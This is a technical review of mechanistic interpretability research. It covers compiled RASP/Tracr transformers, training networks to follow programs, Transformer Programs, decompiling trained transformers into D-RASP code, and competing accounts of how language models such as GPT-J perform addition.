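The main objection to all work with compiled networks is that they differ from trained ones. Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own directions. Trained networks have dense weights and often seem to store more variables than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A method that reads variables off single dimensions could therefore succeed on compiled networks but fail on trained ones. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic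 Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) makes the same point and calls benchmarks of this kind insufficient.

Lindner and colleagues accept the objection and recommend treating a test on compiled networks as "a minimum bar". Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method good enough for trained networks should also work on compiled ones, so a failure on compiled networks is informative. This is plausible but not certain, because some methods might rely on features that only trained networks have, as Lindner and colleagues point out.

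There have been two attempts to make compiled networks more realistic.

#### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress a compiled network's residual stream into fewer dimensions, and kept all other weights fixed. The loss penalized wrong outputs and any difference from the compiled network's values after each layer.

The `frac_prevs` network could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. With 8 dimensions, it dropped the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program does not need to distinguish. The variables that matter for the answer mostly kept their own dimensions, while the position variables overlapped, much as one would expect from superposition.

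One program sorts numbers by counting, for each number, how many numbers in the input are no larger, and using the count as its new position. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its values after each layer had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled network. The compiled network uses a separate dimension for each possible new position, whereas the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single number in one dimension.

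The compressed network could therefore no longer serve as an exact ground truth. Its way of representing a variable changed even though it had started from compiled weights and training had penalized it for departing from them. Compression also preserves much of the compiled network's tidy structure, because parts that were entirely zero stay zero.

#### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new, ordinary transformers so that particular heads and MLPs perform the functions of particular parts of a compiled network. Of the benchmark's 86 networks, 85 follow Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and one follows a simplified version of a mechanism that other researchers proposed for part of GPT-2.

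The training uses interchange interventions, which run a network on one input but overwrite part of it with values from another. The `frac_prevs` program shows how this works. On "xacx", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. On "acxx", it is 0, 0, 1, 1. If one runs the program on "xacx" but overwrites `is_x` with its values for "acxx", the output changes:

```
without the intervention:   1   1/2   1/3   1/2
with the intervention:      0    0    1/3   1/2
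```

Training penalizes the network if it does not produce the second line when the researchers overwrite its MLP for `is_x` in the same way.

This alone did not work well enough, because parts of the network other than the assigned ones also affected the output, even though the assigned parts behaved correctly. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever overwriting an unassigned part changes the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until each network passed both kinds of test on every example in a validation set.

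In the example they show, the resulting weights are distributed very similarly to those of an ordinarily trained network. On 11 tasks, they also applied a circuit-finding method, removed the parts it left out of the circuit and measured the remaining accuracy. The new networks resembled ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks did.

Still, the answer key is less detailed than for a compiled network. The training assigns program steps to whole heads and MLPs but doesn't prescribe how each one represents or computes a variable. The key can therefore be used to check whether a circuit diagram has the right nodes, but not whether an equation for the inside of one MLP is correct. There is also some doubt about the key itself, because the output did change when Gupta and colleagues set unassigned parts to zero instead of overwriting them with values from other inputs. Those parts may play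 some role after all, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

The benchmark separated two circuit-finding methods that an earlier comparison had rated about equal, but the training may have influenced this result. The weaker method depends on gradients, which Gupta and colleagues found were very small in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to pass every test. The ranking might be different for ordinary networks.

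In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same training method to check a test of whether two networks share an algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two count duplicates. For each program, they made 100 networks that differed in design and weights and were all at least 96% accurate.

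The test compares the networks' internal values and gives a score near 1 if it cannot distinguish networks that follow one program from networks that follow another. Scores were high for networks with the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All the networks solve the same task, so comparing their outputs could not have revealed these differences. The scores could be checked only because the programs were known.

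### Adding loops

RASP has no loops that depend on the input. Tracr turns functions of several variables into tables with an entry for every combination of values, so a table that checks whether a ten-letter string is one of 1,000 words would need 26¹⁰ entries, about 140 trillion.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) designed ALTA, a language and compiler without these two limits. An ALTA program describes the MLP with a set of rules, and 1,000 rules would be enough for the 1,000 words. The compiled transformer uses the same weights in every layer, so each added layer repeats the program's step once more.

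One of their programs determines whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. Each position starts with its own digit, and the first position counts as finished. In every layer, a position whose left neighbour is finished combines the neighbour's value with its own. The result is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and 0 otherwise. The position then counts as finished too. On the input 1, 0, 1, this gives:

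```
start:           1  0  1
after layer 1:   1  1  1
after layer 2:   1  1  0
```

The last value is 0 because the string has an even number of ones. The rules stay the same for a string of any length, but a string of 100 digits needs 99 layers.

Shaw and colleagues also compiled a program that adds whole numbers, and the network was correct on every sampled pair with up to 50 digits. A third program solves SCAN, a benchmark where the task is to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The longest commands take up to 512 layers.

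### What training produces instead

Compiling a RASP program into a transformer proves that some setting of the weights carries out the program, which helps settle what transformers can do in principle. It is not evidence that a transformer trained on the same task would learn that program, and when researchers have trained transformers to compare, they have often differed from the compiled ones.

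Shaw and colleagues did this with the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. They trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 digits, using only inputs and correct answers, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 digits. The networks could handle some longer strings, but they failed when a string had more ones than any in training. The step-by-step program would not fail in this way, but another ALTA program would, because it counts all the ones in a single layer and then looks up whether the count is odd or even. Training examples with at most 20 ones don't require the lookup to have entries for larger counts.

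The step-by-step program needs only 7 rules once Shaw and colleagues remove everything the training examples do not require, and the counting program needs 31. Training therefore did not favour the program with the fewest rules. They suggest that the number of layers may matter more, since the counting program needs only one. The comparison is based on which strings the networks got wrong, so it does not establish that the networks count.

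Shaw and colleagues showed that an MLP could learn its part of the step-by-step program. They compiled the rest of the network and trained the MLP on the program's values before and after each step. When the program used relative positions, the MLP learned rules that worked on the longer strings. On SCAN, by contrast, networks trained in the ordinary way did poorly on the test commands, and adding layers did not help, even with 256 to read the command and 256 to produce the actions.

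Weiss and colleagues had found a similar gap in their original experiments. They wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the size each program implies. The best network for each task reached 96% to 100% accuracy, but its attention patterns fully matched the program's for only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker.

The RASP program for sorting needs two layers because it first computes where each token belongs and then moves it there, but transformers with a single layer averaged 99.0%. Their attention was spread fairly evenly, and they seem to have counted how often each token of the small alphabet occurred. For example, if the input has two a's and one b, the output must start with a, a, b, and no token has to be moved. Although the RASP program sorts correctly, it would have been the wrong description of how these networks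 sort.

The programs had some predictive value. The program for reversing a sequence needs two layers, and when Weiss and colleagues removed one, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. They also trained networks on three of the harder tasks with an extra penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. These networks reached more than 99% accuracy with patterns similar to the program's, so a transformer can learn a RASP solution when training steers it there.

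The same seems to hold for larger models. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained three RASP algorithms into an existing language model, because language models rarely learn such algorithms from ordinary text. They could then decode the programs' variables from part of the model's residual stream. Huang and colleagues (2026) still called it an open question whether trained transformers naturally implement simple programs, so they developed a method for extracting RASP programs from them.

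## Can a program be recovered from a network that was trained?

Researchers have recovered programs from trained networks in three ways. They have studied a network by hand and written pseudocode for it, restricted training so that the finished weights can be converted into code, and translated an ordinary network into a program after training. Restricting training guarantees a program but changes the network, whereas translating an ordinary network may not produce a program that people can read.

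### Pseudocode for addition, written by hand

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers. The network reads a question such as 54321+77779= and writes the answer, 132100, from left to right. It therefore has to give the leading digit before it has written any of the digits that a carry could come from, whereas a person would start with the units and have each carry ready when it is needed.

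Quirke and Barez's pseudocode computes each digit of the answer from its own column and the two columns to its right. In condensed form, with column 0 for the units, it is:

```
for each column i, starting from the left:
    carry  = 1 if a[i-1] + b[i-1] >= 10, else 0
    passed = 1 if a[i-1] + b[i-1] == 9 and a[i-2] + b[i-2] >= 10, else 0
    digit  = (a[i] + b[i] + carry + passed) mod 10
```

The variable `passed` covers columns whose digits add up to 9. Such a column produces no carry itself, but it passes one on if it receives one. In 45 + 55, the units add up to 10 and the tens to 9, so the hundreds digit becomes 1 and the answer is 100.

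In 445 + 555, the tens and the hundreds each add up to 9, so the thousands digit depends on a carry from the units, three columns away. The pseudocode checks only two columns back, so it gives 0000 instead of 1000. About 1% of random five-digit sums contain a carry chain of this kind.

The network does have a high loss on such sums, even though the researchers added extra examples of them to the training data. They also trained a second network with different starting weights, a different optimization method and a slightly different answer format, and it had the same weakness. These results are good evidence for the pseudocode, because most descriptions of a network that adds well would not have predicted where it fails.

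Ablations support other parts of the account. Replacing the third head's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The third head therefore seems to add the two digits in a column, and the other two heads presumably handle the carries.

The account is weakest on how the network combines these results. Quirke and Barez propose that one head distinguishes two cases (carry or no carry), another distinguishes three (carry, exactly 9, or neither), and the third gives one of ten digits. The MLP would then look up the answer in a table of 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations. They say they have not shown this experimentally. They also found that the network learned the first two digits of the answer faster than the pseudocode would suggest, and did not work out why.

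### Transformers that convert to code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, tried to make this kind of detective work unnecessary. They restricted a transformer so that every setting of its weights corresponds to a program in a RASP-like subset of Python, and called the result a Transformer Program. The main restrictions are:

- The residual stream consists of named variables, each with its own dimensions. A head or MLP creates a new variable instead of adding to the existing ones.
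- An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each query value there is exactly one key value that matches, and the head copies from the nearest matching position. Some heads count the matches instead.
- An MLP takes two variables and works as a lookup table.

Training adjusts a network in small steps, so it cannot directly learn an all-or-nothing choice, such as which variable a head uses. During training, each choice is instead a weighted mixture of the options. The researchers gradually lower a setting called the temperature, which concentrates the weight on one option. At the end, they keep only the strongest option for each choice and convert the resulting network into a Python program. The program gives the same outputs as that network.

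Friedman and colleagues trained such networks on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used for RASP, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks, 98.4% on a sixth and 75.7% on listing the tokens in order of frequency. The method also worked for finding the names of people, places and organizations in news sentences. The program scored 76.1 on F1, a measure that combines missed names and false alarms, while a standard transformer scored 70.5.

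However, standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the seven algorithmic tasks. Both got worse with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting standard transformers were ahead by more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand that training failed to find.

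The programs are also less readable than the word "program" suggests. One that sorts sequences has about 300 lines, not counting the table of weights that turns its variables into an answer. One of its heads checks whether the input contains a 1 when filling the first positions in the output, and a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds the number, that number becomes more likely at that position. This is a sensible rule of thumb for sorting small numbers, but the program is a collection of such rules. The researchers suggest reading programs for complex tasks as a set of separately understandable functions rather than as a single algorithm.

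#### Checking the programs again

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, pointed out that earlier work graded each output token separately, so an answer with one wrong token out of eight would still score 87.5%. They trained 240 networks for each of nine tasks and reported how often the best one got the whole answer right.

| Task | Tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
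|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| List tokens by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add, with letters marking the digits | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Add | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the perfect score for counting concealed an error. Given seven 4s, the program should return 7 at every position, but it returns 6. A solver that searches for counterexamples found this input, and the code made it possible to see what had gone wrong. The relevant lines count the 4s correctly:

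```
elif q_token in {"4"}:
    return k_token == "4"
```

The head adds up the matches and gets 7. But the last step of the program chooses from a fixed list of labels, and that list stops at 6 because no training example needed a 7. Lee and colleagues then retrained five networks with more examples of large counts. All five were correct on each of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. The missing label was probably not the only problem, since another of the original networks also failed on some inputs with a count of 6.

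Reading the code was much less effective for listing tokens by frequency. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should return 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced this error to a head that correctly counts four 4s. At the second place in the answer, this count lowers the score for 3 by 8.6 but the score for 4 by only 1.4, so 4 comes out ahead. They could explain individual errors this way, but they did not recover the full algorithm of the program, which has more than 2,000 lines and 96 heads and MLPs.

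Converting a network to code can greatly reduce its accuracy. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one addition network got 90.5% of answers right. The program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right, under a slightly different scoring rule. Further training brought the network closer to a program but lowered its accuracy to 56.1%. A Transformer Program describes the final network exactly, but it can be a very poor description of the more accurate network that existed before the choices became discrete.

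#### Formulas instead of tables

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to get shorter programs. In its Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and each of several small MLPs takes two numbers and returns one.

After training, software checks whether each attention head reads from a fixed number of positions back or selects the largest or smallest recent number. For each MLP, it then uses symbolic regression, which searches possible formulas for one that reproduces the recorded inputs and outputs. Finally, it works backwards from the output, substituting the descriptions of the heads and MLPs into one another.

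One task is to decide whether the last two bits differ. With `x` for the current bit and `y` for the one before it, the recovered program amounts to:

```
v      = 3.57 · (y - 0.41) · (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56 · v + 0.17 · x + 0.17 · y
```

These numbers are hard to interpret, but multiplying out the brackets gives `x + y - 2xy`, apart from rounding. This is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

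The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, and they had small errors on five other tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. On the worst task, accuracy was 2%. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formula search could not express, so the success rate applies to tasks that suit the method.

A network's design partly determines which program it learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, networks usually learned `y + ReLU(x - y)`. When the researchers removed the MLPs, the network instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number. Both programs are correct, so a program recovered from a restricted network doesn't show which one an ordinary transformer would learn. The restrictions also limit what the network can compute, and Zhang and colleagues note that some tasks may need more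 layers as the input gets longer.

### From recurrent networks to Python

Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. MIPS, developed by Michaud, Liao and colleagues in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), converts the network's states into whole numbers. This turns the network into a finite-state machine, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. MIPS then uses symbolic regression to look for a formula that reproduces the table, and converts the formula into Python code.

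To illustrate, suppose that a network keeps track of whether it has read an odd number of ones. If its states fall into two groups, 0 for even and 1 for odd, the table has four entries:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next state is 1 exactly when the current state and the input differ, so one line of code replaces the table and works for inputs of any length.

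MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 solved 30. Michaud and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4 failed on 13 of the tasks MIPS solved. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this comparison is of little use for judging current language models, but it shows that MIPS does not depend on code written by people. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, MIPS was perfect on 21 of the 24 whole-number tasks, one more than the Discrete Transformer. MIPS could not handle the five continuous tasks because it needs states that it can turn into whole numbers.

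### Translating an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues take a transformer with GPT-2's architecture, trained in the usual way, and translate it into D-RASP, their dialect of RASP. They call this decompiling, after the software that turns machine code back into readable code.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per vocabulary token, where the entry for the token at that position is 1 and the rest are 0. The variable `pos` encodes the position in the same way. Unlike in standard RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a score and `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores, which makes an exact translation possible. Another operation, `project`, converts a variable into logits.

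#### Multiplying out the network

At the start, the residual stream at a position is the sum `E·token + P·pos`, where `E` and `P` are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. An attention head with query matrix `Q` and key matrix `K` computes its score for positions `i` and `j` by multiplying two such sums together. Multiplying them out gives four terms:

```
token(i)ᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKE) · token(j)
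token(i)ᵀ · (EᵀQᵀKP) · pos(j)
pos(i)ᵀ   · (PᵀQᵀKE) · token(j)
pos(i)ᵀ   · (PᵀQᵀKP) · pos(j)
```

Each term becomes one `select`, and the matrix in brackets is a constant that comes from the weights. The matrix in the first line has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row "a" and column "b" is the amount this term adds to the score when the current token is "a" and the other is "b". A reader can interpret that number directly, whereas the original network spreads the same information over query and key vectors whose individual entries usually have no clear meaning.

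The head's output splits in the same way, into a weighted average of `token` and a weighted average of `pos`. These are new variables, and the next layer's scores involve every pair of variables, old and new. An MLP becomes an element-wise operation that takes all existing variables as input.

Layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its spread. An exact translation requires a linear step, so a fixed multiplier has to replace this division. Huang and colleagues fit such multipliers to each trained network and test whether the network's behavior changes. They report that the replacement tends to work for networks that perform well on inputs longer than those used in training.

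The translation of a network with four layers and four heads per layer would have 16,201,616 lines. The researchers calculated this figure with a formula and never wrote the program out. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head adds a new version of every existing variable, so four heads multiply the number by five, and the procedure then doubles it by giving each variable its own element-wise operation. Nearly all of the lines come from the fourth layer, where each of the four heads needs a `select` for every pair of 2,000 variables, for a total of 4 × 2,000², or 16 million.

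#### Cutting the program down

The second step removes as much of this program as possible. The researchers attach an adjustable gate to each part of the program. A closed gate replaces the part with zero or another constant. They train the gates so that as many as possible close while the outputs stay similar to the original network's. They do this first for groups of lines and later for single lines, so the whole program never has to exist at once.

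With more pressure to close gates, the program gets shorter but matches the network less well. Huang and colleagues try several levels of pressure and select the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. If no program reaches 90%, they count the decompilation as a failure.

They also try to replace the learned matrices with primitives, which are simple named operations from a library. For example, `k==q` gives a high score when the key and the query are the same, and `k==q-1` when the key is one position before the query. For element-wise operations, one primitive puts a 1 at the largest entry of a list and 0 everywhere else. A primitive stays in the program only if the program still matches the network well enough.

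The 16-million-line translation came from a network that finds the most frequent token in a string, and it was reduced to a three-line program. The program weights every position equally, so the average of `token` contains each token's share of the input. It uses these shares as logits and outputs the token with the largest one. A one-layer network for the same task had a 56-line translation, which was reduced to an equivalent three-line program. The larger network's three extra layers evidently made no difference to the algorithm.

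### Copying a string without repeated tokens

For copying a string in which no token occurs twice, every operation in the recovered program is a primitive. Leaving out the special treatment of markers such as SEP, which separates the string from its copy, the program is:

```
s1      = select(k=pos, q=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1      = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2      = select(k=a1, q=token, op=(k==q))
a2      = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
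logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
```

Suppose that the network has to copy "dac" and has already written the "d". The first two lines store the preceding token at each position:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | BOS | d | a | c | SEP | d |
| `a1` | – | BOS | d | a | c | SEP |

BOS marks the beginning of the input. The current token, at position 5, is "d". The third line selects position 2, where `a1` is "d", and the fourth line retrieves the token there, "a". The last line outputs "a". In the next step the current token is "a", so `s2` selects position 3 and the output is "c".

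At SEP there is no letter to continue from yet, so a special rule retrieves the first token of the string. After "c" there is nothing left to copy, and a constant that slightly favours the end marker ends the output.

The program also shows why the string must not contain repeats. In "dacab", "a" comes before both "c" and "b", so two positions would match and the average would mix the two letters. For strings that may repeat single tokens but not pairs of neighbouring tokens, Huang and colleagues recovered two different programs from different networks. One uses an element-wise operation to track groups of three tokens, while the other only selects and aggregates.

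Researchers had already described this two-step lookup in language models, where they call the second head an induction head. Friedman and colleagues' smallest program has the same two steps. Its task involves finding the number that last followed a given letter. The restrictions on their network helped produce these steps, but the copying network had no such restrictions.

### Nested brackets in four lines

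Another network learned strings of nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket, "b" for a closing one and no more than four brackets open at once. At each position it has to indicate every token that could come next. The recovered program is:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
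```

The first line has no selectors, so it gives all positions up to the current one the same weight, and `a1` contains the shares of BOS, "a" and "b". According to Huang and colleagues, the second line allows "a" if fewer than four brackets are open, "b" if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are open. The sigmoid function then gives a separate yes-or-no result for each token.

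The number of open brackets is the share of "a" minus the share of "b", divided by the share of BOS. The division is needed because the difference also depends on the string's length. A difference of one tenth could mean one open bracket in a short string or several in a long one. There is always exactly one BOS, so its share is the share of a single token.

| Input after BOS | Share of BOS | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Open brackets | Allowed next |
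|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | a, end |
| aab | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | b |

The crucial line of this program, unlike that of the copying program, relies on a function with no readable definition. The code gives only the name `element_wise_op`, which stands for a learned function. The researchers ran it on 11 sample inputs, displayed the results as a heatmap (a grid in which colour shows the size of each number), and inferred the bracket rule from the pattern. The rule is therefore their interpretation, and the program's match accuracy does not test it. The function takes only three shares as input, so the rule would be fairly easy to check on many more combinations.

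Networks for brackets up to depth two and depth twelve used similar algorithms but gave "a" and "b" different weights in the first line of the program, which made the rest more complicated.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues were interested in length generalisation, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. A natural explanation is that the network learns that program. Earlier work had compared the tasks that have short programs with the tasks transformers generalise on, but nobody had extracted programs from the trained networks to test this explanation.

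D-RASP is well suited to this test because it is closely related to C-RASP, the counting variant in which theorists have stated much of the conjecture. Huang and colleagues prove that the two express exactly the same functions if D-RASP programs omit `pos`, round their values, and use only certain numbers in their matrices.

They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task they tried several network sizes and kept at least the one that generalised best. The tasks were algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules), such as the nested brackets.

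| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The results support the part of the conjecture that had lacked evidence. In 17 of 22 cases, a network that generalized contained a short program. Each program matches its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so the few parts left after pruning are enough to account for most of the network's behavior at lengths it was never trained on.

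The six failures among the other networks are harder to interpret. The researchers measured match accuracy at lengths up to 150, including lengths at which these networks make mistakes, so a matching program would have had to reproduce those mistakes. When they used only the training lengths, they could decompile some networks that had not generalised, but not others. A network that does not generalise to longer inputs may therefore still contain a short program that works only on short inputs.

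For five of the formal languages, the network generalised but the method found no short program. Either these networks work in some other way or the method missed the program. It can miss one if, for example, layer normalisation has no linear substitute. This substitution failed for the network trained on brackets up to depth three, although the method could decompile the networks for depths two, four and twelve. Huang and colleagues think such cases are uncommon.

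Whether decompilation works also depends on whether the network generalises, which varies with its starting weights, its architecture and when training stops. The table describes the best network for each task rather than a typical one.

### What a decompiled program leaves open

The networks in these experiments were small, typically with one to four layers, up to four heads per layer and vectors of at most 256 numbers, and each network learned a single task. They also used absolute position encodings, in which each position has its own learned vector. Most recent language models represent position differently. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it. Many of the programs they recovered do not use `pos` at all.

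How much a reader learns from a program depends on how many of its lines are primitives. In the program for sorting a list of numbers, the first line is a learned matrix that favours numbers slightly larger than the current one, so that the network can output the next number in order. A second learned function turns the result into a definite choice, or into the end marker if no larger number remains. Neither step corresponds to a primitive, so readers have to rely on heatmaps to understand them, as with the program for brackets. *Decompiling Transformers*, a web page that accompanies the paper by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers click on a line of code to view the numbers behind it. This makes the heatmaps easy to inspect, but readers still have to work out what they mean.

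A successful program may also disagree with its network on up to 10% of inputs, and those inputs may have something in common. The addition network that Quirke and Barez studied does badly on long chains of carries, which occur in only about 1% of random sums. A program that added correctly would probably have a match accuracy near 99% on that network, well above the threshold, but would miss the network's best-documented flaw. Pruning offers some protection because it can only keep or simplify what the network already computes. But the gates close whenever closing them changes few enough answers, so a part of the network that matters only for rare inputs would be among the first that pruning removes.

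## Do equations or programs describe what large language models do?

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, and arithmetic is a small part of that. Addition is still a good test case, because researchers have used an equation, a list of rules and a diagram to describe how language models add. The models they studied, GPT-J (2021) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), are old, so current models may add differently.

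### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models represent every number in these sums, and every answer, as a single token, so they have to produce the answer in one step rather than digit by digit.

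The researchers first examined the vectors for numbers after GPT-J's first layer. A Fourier transform showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The vectors also had a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly on a straight line. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100, partly because it was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their formula for the vector of a number `a` is:

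```
helix(a) = C · [ a,  cos(2πa/2),    sin(2πa/2),
                     cos(2πa/5),    sin(2πa/5),
                     cos(2πa/10),   sin(2πa/10),
                     cos(2πa/100),  sin(2πa/100) ]
```

`C` is a matrix of constants that the researchers fit separately for each layer. One circle combined with a straight line would give a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, but here four circles share one line.

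On this account, the model adds by turning the helices for `a` and `b` into the helix for `a + b`, much as the Clock algorithm adds angles. For 36 + 59, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn on the circle with period 10, and 59 is at 9/10. The two angles add up to 15/10 of a turn, the same position as 5/10, where all numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle with period 100, the sum is at 95/100 of a turn. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles, so only the straight line can distinguish them.

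#### How much the formula recovers

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum, such as 12 + 59, and replaced the vector for the first number with the vector the formula gives for another number, such as 36. They measured how much this raised the logit of 95, the correct answer to the new sum. The table gives the average rise for several replacements, each at the layer where it worked best.

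| Replacement vector | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real vector for the number | 8.34 |
| Helix formula, nine terms | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the real vectors vary most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real vector. It also worked on numbers left out of the fit, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula would not fit just any data. However, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. The vectors probably contain something else that those tasks use.

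For GPT-J, a good fit alone would have been misleading. A straight line fitted to its number vectors explained 99.7% of the variance (R² = 0.997). But when the researchers added numbers by adding their positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. The errors around the line are small, but neighbouring numbers are also close together, so a small error can give the wrong sum.

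The researchers then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons (4,587) were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the prompts correctly when the rest stayed at their average values. When the researchers replaced the input to each of these neurons with a sum of waves in `a`, `b` and `a + b`, the model kept roughly 75% of that performance. Each neuron's formula has 27 fitted constants, for a total of about 124,000, compared with five in Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition.

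Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so the trigonometric identities in their account are a hypothesis. They also found no simple trigonometric formula for how individual neurons affect the logits.

Even so, the helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose that a model scored each candidate answer to 36 + 59 by its closeness to 95 on the four circles, weighted equally:

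| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | -1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.809 | 3.81 |

An answer off by ten would be much easier to confuse with the correct answer than one off by one. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. A failure to carry could produce the same pattern, but answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the sum required a carry.

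### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide.

They first found the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. On a scale where the full Llama3-8B scores 1 and a version with every part held at its average scores 0, these parts alone scored 0.96. In the MLPs of the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough. They then plotted when each neuron was active. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls within a certain range.

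Several rules apply to 226 - 68. Each slightly raises the logit of 158, and together they raise it above the logits of other answers, though no single rule gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation in Llama3-8B to at least one type of rule. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron and the prompts covered by the rule overlapped by more than 60%.

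The researchers tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons that implement one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons whose rules apply to a particular prompt also lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

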